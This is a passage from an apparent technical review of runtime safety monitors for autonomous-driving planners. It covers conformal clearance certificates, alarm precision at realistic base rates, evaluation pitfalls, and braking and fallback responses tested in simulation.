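Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, avoid the need for a probability of failure. They calculate a distance, called a certificate, that the selected trajectory should keep from other road users. The method is split conformal prediction, which uses one set of drives to measure how wrong the planner's expectations can be:

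1. Fix the complete procedure, including the forecasts, the candidates and the rule for selecting one.
2. Let the planner select a trajectory in each calibration session and calculate its planned margin m, the smallest distance to any road user in the forecasts.
3. Calculate the margin h again with the positions that the road users actually took. The residual m − h is positive if the planner was too optimistic.
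4. If a session contains several decisions, keep only the largest residual as the session's score.
5. Sort the scores of the n sessions from lowest to highest and take number k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − η)⌉, where η is the error rate to allow. Call this score q.
6. For a new decision, subtract q from the planned margin. The certificate is m − q.

The proof is a ranking argument. If the new session is comparable to the calibration sessions, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. The chance that its score is no higher than q is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − η. When the score is no higher than q, m − h ≤ q, so h is at least m − q. The argument doesn't require accurate forecasts, but poor forecasts increase q and so shorten the certified distances.

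With 99 sessions and an allowed error rate of 10%, k is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.8 m. A trajectory with a planned margin of 2.5 m gets a certificate of 1.7 m. One with a planned margin of 0.5 m gets −0.3 m, so the method cannot rule out contact.

The margin h must also never overestimate the distance between two vehicles. Chang and Ahmed measure the gaps along the ego vehicle's length and width and compute h with a smooth formula that never exceeds the larger gap. That gap is never longer than the actual distance. For example, if a parallel car is 3 m ahead and 4 m to the side, the larger gap is 4 m and the nearest corners are 5 m apart. The guarantee for h therefore also holds for the actual distance.

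The method doesn't need crash labels because every session provides a distance. If the planner expected to pass a cyclist at 2.0 m and the recorded position would have left 1.2 m, the residual is 0.8 m. Nobody came close to crashing, so a yes-or-no label would record only that there was no crash. The method does need the recorded positions of all nearby road users, as RiskMonitor's labels do. The forecasts in the experiment covered at most 12 road users, but the measured distances included everyone, so road users missing from the forecasts increased the residuals.

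For road edges, the residuals would have to come from executed drives, because the uncertainty is in how far the vehicle will stray from its planned path.

### How much clearance the method can certify

Chang and Ahmed tested the method on one decision from each of 300 nuPlan sessions, using 150 for calibration and 150 for testing. The planner was PDM-Closed, which generates 15 candidate trajectories by hand-written rules, but the method does not depend on how a planner produces them.

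They compared two ways of calculating the planned margin. One uses a single forecast. The other samples many possible futures and averages the margins in the worst 10% or 30% of them, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Results for the worst 10% were:

| Planned margin | Allowed error rate | Correction q | Distance at least as large as certified | Certificate of zero or more | Certified but made contact |
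|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 10% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% | 0.7% |
| Worst 10% | 10% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| Single forecast | 5% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% | 0.7% |
| Worst 10% | 5% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% | 1.3% |

The fall in the correction from 1.43 m to 0.03 m overstates the improvement, because the pessimistic margin is already smaller before any correction. The share of non-negative certificates is a fairer measure. It rises from 68.7% to 87.3% when the margin is reduced where the forecasts are uncertain instead of by 1.43 m everywhere.

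The additional certificates included errors. Three of the 150 test trajectories had a non-negative certificate but would have made contact, compared with one for the single forecast. Both error rates are well within the allowed 10%, and the difference is too small to show that either method is safer.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over comparable sessions, so it can fail for a particular kind of road. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated the single forecast separately in each city, with 50 sessions each, the correction was 0.15 m in Pittsburgh, 0.66 m in Boston and 2.70 m in Singapore. The combined correction of 1.43 m would probably be too small for Singapore and larger than necessary for Pittsburgh. Corrections for the pessimistic margin varied much less, from 0.02 to 0.24 m.

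The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a correction that is too small. With 99 sessions and a target of 90%, the true coverage for a particular set usually lies between 83% and 95%. More sessions narrow that range.

Another limitation is that the error rate is calculated over all sessions, including those without a usable certificate. If a method certified only 20% of trajectories, half of its certificates could be wrong and the overall error rate would still be within a 10% limit. Judging how far to trust a certificate once it has been issued requires a different guarantee.

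An error rate of 10% is very high for driving. The planner that Peng and colleagues tested in different kinds of simulated traffic collided in about 2% of drives. A monitor that certified every trajectory of such a planner as free of contact would be wrong in about 2% of drives, so it would meet the 10% limit without detecting anything. Unlike such a monitor, the certificate provides a distance for each trajectory.

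FAIL-Detect's threshold for robot arms uses the same ranking argument to limit false alarms on successful runs. Chang and Ahmed's method instead limits how often the planner keeps less distance than promised, which is closer to what a passenger cares about.

### Why the guarantee does not extend to closed-loop driving

The procedure has to stay the same after calibration. Retraining the forecaster, adding candidates or changing the selection rule changes the residuals, so developers must calibrate again. When Chang and Ahmed selected trajectories by clearance first and progress second, their choice differed from PDM-Closed's own in about 90% of the 300 sessions. Calibrating after selection matters because a planner that prefers large predicted margins tends to select the trajectories whose margins it overestimates.

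Driving on the selected trajectory creates a further problem because, in closed loop, each decision affects the situations that follow, whereas the calibration residuals come from recorded traffic and plans that nobody executed. A correction calibrated on one decision per session also does not cover the roughly 150 decisions in a simulated nuPlan drive. The theory allows for several decisions per session by using the largest residual in step 4, but this would usually increase the correction.

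Chang and Ahmed also ran 50 closed-loop scenarios in which a negative planned margin could override PDM-Closed's choice. They used the margin without the conformal correction and claim no guarantee for this test. The planner kept its original choice in 93.2% of 5,409 decisions. The average minimum clearance was 1.24 m with the intervention and 1.22 m without it, and the collision score did not change. For a closed-loop guarantee, they would have to calibrate on complete simulated drives with the intervention active, and the guarantee would hold only for traffic like the simulator's.

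The number of sessions also limits how small the allowed error rate can be. The rank k must not exceed n, which requires

n ≥ 1/η − 1.

An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 sessions, one in 10,000 requires 9,999, and one in a million requires 999,999. Cutting all 1,282 hours of nuPlan recordings into 15-second pieces would give only about 308,000 pieces, and pieces of the same drive are not separate sessions. With fewer sessions than the minimum, the correction is infinite and no trajectory gets a certificate. With exactly the minimum, the correction equals the largest residual in the set, so a single badly wrong forecast among a million sessions could leave almost every trajectory without a usable certificate.

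## How good are the alarms, and does braking on them prevent collisions?

A monitor with neither calibrated scores nor a guarantee can still be useful if enough of its alarms are real and the vehicle can act on them in time. Benchmark results rarely include the share of alarms that would be real on the road, because it depends on how rare failures are there. That share can be calculated from three figures: the share of failures the monitor catches (r), the share of safe decisions it flags (f) and the base rate of failures (π).

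share of alarms that are real = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

### From benchmark figures to alarms

For collisions in reactive traffic, REDOUBT's FPR95 averages 58% over the four planners that Wang and colleagues tested. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions lead to a collision. A threshold that catches 95 of them also flags about 5,740 of the 9,900 safe decisions, so only one alarm in 61 flags a decision that leads to a collision. A vehicle that braked on every alarm would brake at more than half of its decisions.

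Catching 95% of failures is a demanding target, and a stricter threshold makes the alarms more reliable. The table applies the formula to REDOUBT, RiskMonitor-G and the Structured Representation Probe, which was trained on failures in the CARLA simulator.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Safe cases flagged | Real alarms, base rate 1% | Real alarms, base rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDOUBT, collisions | 95% | 58% | 1 in 61 | 1 in 6,100 |
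| RiskMonitor-G on UniAD | 70% | 10.4% | 1 in 16 | 1 in 1,500 |
| RiskMonitor-G on UniAD | 50% | 2.6% | 1 in 6 | 1 in 500 |
| Probe on VAD | 56% | 5% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 900 |

These studies define failure differently, so the table can't be used to rank the monitors. It does show how much the share of correct alarms depends on the base rate. Xiong and colleagues report that when RiskMonitor-G catches half of the positive cases, 63% of its alarms are correct on recorded drives and 95% are correct in simulated emergencies, where half of the plans are positive. But it flags almost the same share of safe plans in both settings, 2.6% and 2.7%.

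A monitor that catches 95% of failures can flag at most 0.96% of safe decisions if half of its alarms are to be real and 1% of decisions are failures. If one in 10,000 decisions is a failure, the limit is 0.0095%, and all of these monitors far exceed both limits.

### Counting events instead of frames

A driver does not experience frames. One dangerous situation produces several positive frames in a row, and one misjudged parked van produces several false alarms in a row. Xiong and colleagues therefore also count events on the nuScenes drives:

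- **A collision episode** is an unbroken run of positive frames. The monitor detects it if an alarm occurs between three seconds before its start and its end.
- **A false-alarm event** is an unbroken run of flagged frames with no positive frame during it or in the next three seconds.

They then set each monitor's threshold to produce a chosen rate of false-alarm events. Each cell gives the share of episodes that RiskMonitor-G detected, followed by the share that the hand-written overlap rule detected.

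| Planner | One false alarm every 2 minutes | Every minute | Every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53% / 39% | 69% / 68% | 84% / 75% |
| VAD | 34% / 31% | 46% / 46% | 71% / 48% |
| GenAD | 48% / 43% | 69% / 60% | 77% / 67% |
| SparseDrive | 54% / 44% | 58% / 66% | 73% / 70% |

RiskMonitor-G usually does better than the rule, but the difference is statistically clear in only four of the twelve comparisons. Even at 30 false alarms an hour, it misses about half of the episodes or more. Because the label includes near approaches, a new episode starts every 26 to 45 seconds, depending on the planner. Real crashes are far rarer, so warnings of real crashes would make up a much smaller share of the alarms.

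Counting events ignores how long each alarm lasts. An alarm that never stopped would count as one event per 20-second scene, or at most three a minute, yet it would detect every episode. Xiong and colleagues limit this problem by lowering the threshold only until the false-alarm rate first reaches its target. Reporting the share of driving time spent under alarm would address the problem more directly.

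### How much driving would show one false alarm an hour?

The nuScenes validation set contains 150 scenes, about 50 minutes of driving. Xiong and colleagues say that this is too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A monitor that averages one false alarm an hour would therefore have a 43% chance of raising none in 50 minutes. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in the whole set, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate would be 3.6 an hour.

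Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one an hour takes 3.0 hours without a false alarm, because e^(−T) must be at most 0.05, where T is the length of the test in hours. If one false alarm occurs, the test must last 4.7 hours in total. A monitor with a true rate just below one an hour will almost always fail this test. A monitor with a true rate of one false alarm every ten hours would pass the three-hour version 74% of the time.

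The testing time needed grows in proportion to the target time between false alarms. Showing that a monitor raises at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 alarm-free hours, more than twice the 1,282 hours in nuPlan. The test must also include enough failures, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would pass the false-alarm part.

### Ways a test can mislead

**Frames from the same drive are not independent.** The earlier estimate of two points either way for an AUROC of 90% does not account for this. Xiong and colleagues resample whole scenes 2,000 times and recalculate the AUROC each time. For RiskMonitor-G on UniAD, the interval is 85.9% to 94.0%, twice as wide as the earlier estimate. Their simulated emergencies provide six times as many samples, but from only 14 scenes. The interval for these is even wider, at 80.8% to 92.9%.

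Resampling also allows a fairer comparison between two monitors. On UniAD, the intervals for RiskMonitor-G and the version without geometry overlap slightly. But the same scenes are easy or hard for both monitors, so Xiong and colleagues calculate the difference within each resample. It averages 7.9 points, with an interval from 3.6 to 12.4, so the difference is clear despite the overlap.

Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their main comparisons. If 2% of their 19,685 test scenarios ended in an at-fault collision, there were about 400 collisions, and an AUROC of 76% would be uncertain by nearly three points either way. The uncertainty would be larger if some scenarios came from the same drive. On this estimate, a ten-point gain over the energy score is too large to be noise, but gains of one point may be noise.

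**The threshold may come from the test data.** Liang and colleagues set the probe's 5% operating point on the same routes they evaluated, which no one could do before a real drive. In a stricter test, they fixed the thresholds in advance on other routes. On 220 new routes, the probe then flagged 6.4% of negative steps with DriveTransformer, 5.5% with UniAD and 2.7% with VAD. For VAD, fixing the threshold in advance also reduced the share of failures caught from 79% to 69%. The event counts for RiskMonitor have the same flaw, since Xiong and colleagues chose its thresholds on the validation drives.

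**The test may repeat the training rule.** RiskMonitor's test labels come from the same collision loss as its training labels. The overlap rule reproduces every label when it is given true future positions instead of forecasts, so a monitor with perfect forecasts would get a perfect score even where the rule is wrong. For example, the rule encloses vehicles in boxes aligned with the coordinate axes. Around a car 4.1 m long and 1.85 m wide at 45 degrees to the axes, the corners of the box lie up to 2 m from the car's side, and the rule adds a one-metre margin to that. A plan can therefore get a positive label while keeping a comfortable distance. REDOUBT's closed-loop test avoids this problem.

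**The vehicle may never drive the plan.** In the nuScenes test, the vehicle executes none of the plans. Xiong and colleagues record UniAD's plans before its last adjustment to avoid collisions, so the monitor never scores the final plan. That adjustment can't explain why the overlap rule's alarms are so often right.

**The evaluation may leave out the hardest frames.** UniAD forecasts movement only for objects it tracks, so Xiong and colleagues excluded the 1,369 frames, out of 6,019, in which it tracked no vehicle. Many of those frames probably showed empty roads, but this rule would also exclude a frame whose only car UniAD failed to detect.

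### Alarms for objects the planner missed

Undetected objects are a good test of whether an alarm adds anything to the planner's own view. Xiong and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of safe plans raise an alarm and measured what RiskMonitor-G catches:

| Planner | Collisions with undetected objects | Collisions with detected objects |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 17.5% | 78.8% |
| VAD | 75.0% | 69.8% |
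| GenAD | 63.8% | 77.0% |
| SparseDrive | 77.6% | 72.9% |

The monitor detects almost none of these collisions on UniAD but does much better on the other planners. UniAD gives the monitor only the objects it tracks, whereas the other three give it their 100 most confident candidate objects, including many below the usual detection cut-off. A low-confidence or misplaced candidate may be enough to raise the risk score. The UniAD figure comes from only about 40 frames, so its exact value is uncertain, but the gap is large. A company could probably narrow it by also giving the monitor UniAD's rejected detections.

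### Braking in simulated emergencies

Xiong and colleagues tested whether braking on the alarms prevents collisions in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders new camera images from recorded nuScenes scenes as the vehicle moves. Each scenario adds a road user on a collision course with the vehicle. The road user stands in the vehicle's path in ten scenarios, approaches head-on in five and comes from the side in five.

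They first measured how well the monitors rank UniAD's plans in these emergencies. No monitor saw the test scene during training.

| Method | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|
| RiskMonitor-G | 87.2% | 88.5% |
| Overlap rule | 79.8% | 72.3% |
| Gaussian mixture over the forecasts | 78.2% | 77.7% |
| RiskMonitor without geometry | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| Plan vector only | 64.1% | 59.6% |
| Dropout | 50.4% | 50.5% |

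Dropout does no better than chance here. RiskMonitor-G's advantage over the overlap rule is clear for AP but not for AUROC, where the interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 14.4 points.

For the braking test, they ran each scenario 50 times, 1,000 runs in all. At the first step where the risk reaches the threshold, the vehicle starts to brake at up to 6 m/s² and keeps the brake on until the run ends. From 10 m/s, it needs about 10 m to stop. UniAD runs with its own collision-avoiding adjustment throughout. The table gives collision rates:

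| Scenario | UniAD alone | With RiskMonitor-G | Without geometry | With overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Frontal | 85.2% | 55.6% | 43.6% | 81.6% |
| Side | 70.0% | 14.8% | 30.0% | 16.8% |
| Average of the three | 63.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% | 33.3% |

Braking on RiskMonitor-G's alarms cuts the average collision rate by 63%, so the alarms often come early enough to prevent a collision. NeuroNCAP's baseline, which brakes for any detected object in a corridor ahead, has an average collision rate of 69.9%. It collides in 9.6% of the stationary runs but in every frontal and side run. In the side runs, the other road user may enter the corridor too late for braking to prevent the collision.

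The overlap rule does almost as well as RiskMonitor-G when the obstacle stands still or comes from the side. It barely helps against oncoming cars, and even with RiskMonitor-G more than half of those runs end in a collision. Braking works poorly there because the other car may keep coming after the vehicle has stopped. The version without geometry has the lowest frontal collision rate, perhaps because it relies less on UniAD's forecasts of fast oncoming cars. But each frontal scenario accounts for 20 percentage points of that rate, so the 12-point difference between the two versions could come from a single scenario. The braking results have no confidence intervals.

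The two versions also differ in how readily they brake. Xiong and colleagues choose each threshold to maximise Youden's J, the share of positive steps caught minus the share of negative steps flagged. On the data used to set the thresholds, the version without geometry flagged 19% of negative steps on average, and RiskMonitor-G flagged 13%. More frequent braking lowers the collision rate in this test whether or not the alarms are accurate.

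The experiments lack a useful control, a vehicle that brakes from the first step of every run. It would probably never hit a stationary obstacle, and comparing its collision rate with the others would show how much the monitors contribute by selecting when to brake. Without that control, the results show that braking on these alarms prevents many collisions in emergencies, but not that the alarms identify when braking is needed.

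### The cost of needless braking

Every NeuroNCAP scenario is dangerous, so the experiment could not measure how false alarms would affect an ordinary journey. Xiong and colleagues call the braking policy a proof of concept and do not claim it is ready for the road. A rough calculation suggests that its thresholds would be far too sensitive for ordinary driving. A run contains between 11 and 12 scored steps on average. If RiskMonitor-G flagged 13% of safe steps independently, almost 80% of completely safe runs would contain a false alarm, and the vehicle would then stay stopped. Real alarms cluster, which would lower that figure, but not enough to make the policy usable.

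Braking for a real danger can also create another one. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) adds emergency braking to a learned driving model and follows what happens in the 35 test scenes where the model had caused a collision:

| Outcome with emergency braking | Scenes |
|---|---|
| At-fault collision remains | 9 |
| Full score | 9 |
| Another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind | 11 |
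| Vehicle leaves the road or its permitted corridor | 4 |
| Too little progress | 2 |

At-fault collisions fall by three quarters in these scenes, but only a quarter of the scenes end well. A benchmark that counts only at-fault collisions would treat the 11 rear-end collisions as successes. Drivers behind might brake sooner in reality, but if the monitor often stops the vehicle without a visible reason, avoiding a collision would regularly depend on their doing so.

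A large simulation can also leave the rate of needless braking uncertain. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) runs 200,000 trials in which the vehicle ahead brakes. Its system misses only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But only 18 trials needed no braking, and the system braked in four of them, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 9% to 45%. The low miss rate also does not carry over to crossing traffic, where the system misses 24.2% of avoidable collisions.

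A better test counts both kinds of error separately. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) records missed episodes of necessary braking and unnecessary hard braking over 155 simulated routes with three random seeds. It also asks whether braking could have prevented each collision. Side and rear impacts do not qualify, and for the rest the need to brake must arise at least

v/6 + 0.4 seconds

before contact, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 12 m/s, that is 2.4 seconds. Most collisions on its routes fail this test, so even a perfect alarm connected only to the brakes would not have prevented them.

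Liang and colleagues report an average warning time of 0.7 to 1.2 seconds for the probe, counting missed failures as zero. Among the failures the probe catches, the average is 1.4 to 1.7 seconds. By the same formula, that is enough time for a complete stop from only about 6 to 8 m/s (22 to 29 km/h). At higher speeds, braking would reduce the force of the impact without preventing it. Liang and colleagues did not test any response to the alerts.

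### Responses gentler than an emergency stop

Some systems are designed to correct the plan before a stop becomes necessary. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) combines a learned driving system with a simpler safety layer that can brake. When the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety layer can send it to the planner as a constraint, so that the planner can still find a way around it. This avoided an emergency stop in 29 of 39 nuPlan cases. In CARLA, the planner replanned too late or not at all, and every run ended early. The safety layer could also use lane positions to identify some supposed obstacles as outside the vehicle's lane, and then release the throttle instead of braking hard.

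*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) instead requires every planned trajectory to come with a fail-safe one, so the vehicle already has an alternative if the plan later looks too risky. A checker calculates all the space that other road users could occupy under worst-case assumptions and accepts the fail-safe trajectory only if it avoids that space. The check does not rely on predicting what other road users will do, but it does rely on detecting them. Worst-case assumptions can also rule out reasonable manoeuvres in dense traffic, where another driver could in theory swerve at any moment.

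*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) applied a similar trajectory check to a race car, in simulation and on data recorded from the real vehicle. Such checks still need a last resort for when no option passes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) verifies recovery manoeuvres before driving them. If none passes, it brakes cautiously, and this braking does not have to meet the same standard.

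An early alarm helps little if the response is too weak. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested a monitor that rejects commands likely to cause a crash or make the trip impossible to complete. A fallback controller then keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down. With deliberately faulty commands, the share of successful trips rose from 44% to 73%. The fallback had taken over in all 30 remaining failures, 21 of which happened in dense traffic.

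Tsai and Hariri also measured unnecessary interventions on trips without faults. The monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. The success rates on these trips are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably very few trips. Still, the same kind of test would be useful for RiskMonitor's braking policy.

Handing control to a person is a common suggestion, and Wang and colleagues name it as a possible response to REDOUBT's alarms but do not test it. A handover needs more warning than braking because the person has to look up, understand the scene and choose an action. By Liang and colleagues' count, the probe can warn at most two seconds ahead, which is probably too short for someone who has stopped paying attention. A person who receives 30 false alarms an hour may also start to ignore them.

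A vehicle with more time could query a slower but more capable model. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present SIGMA, a system that does this only when the answer would change the plan. SIGMA generates several plausible versions of an uncertain scene, plans a path in each and estimates the expected planning gain, which is how much better the vehicle could drive if the true version were known.

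Suppose the vehicle detects an object in its lane that has a 70% chance of being an empty bag and a 30% chance of being a concrete block. Driving round it carries a penalty of 10 units for time, distance and risk, and driving over a bag carries a penalty of 6. Identifying the object would have a 70% chance of reducing the penalty by 4 units, so the expected gain is 2.8. If the same object lay on the pavement, the vehicle would drive the same way in either case and the gain would be zero, however uncertain the detection was. SIGMA subtracts penalties for computation and delay from the gain. It sends a request only if the result is large enough and the answer should arrive before the vehicle reaches the object.

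On a 110 m route in CARLA with four unfamiliar objects, SIGMA requested help twice, while a system that requests help every five seconds did so four times. SIGMA finished in an average of 22.4 seconds over ten repetitions, compared with 24.1 for the fixed-interval system and 25.9 without help. In a separate test with up to two unfamiliar objects and 30 runs per setting, SIGMA was slightly slower than the fixed-interval system with zero or one object, but faster with two. Its success rate with two objects was also more than 6% higher than the next best system's.

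The largest gain, a 26% shorter trip, comes from one junction scenario in which SIGMA overtook a slow vehicle that the other system followed. These are small tests in one simulator, and they mostly measure efficiency. SIGMA cannot help in a sudden emergency, because it requests advice only when there is time to wait for the reply.
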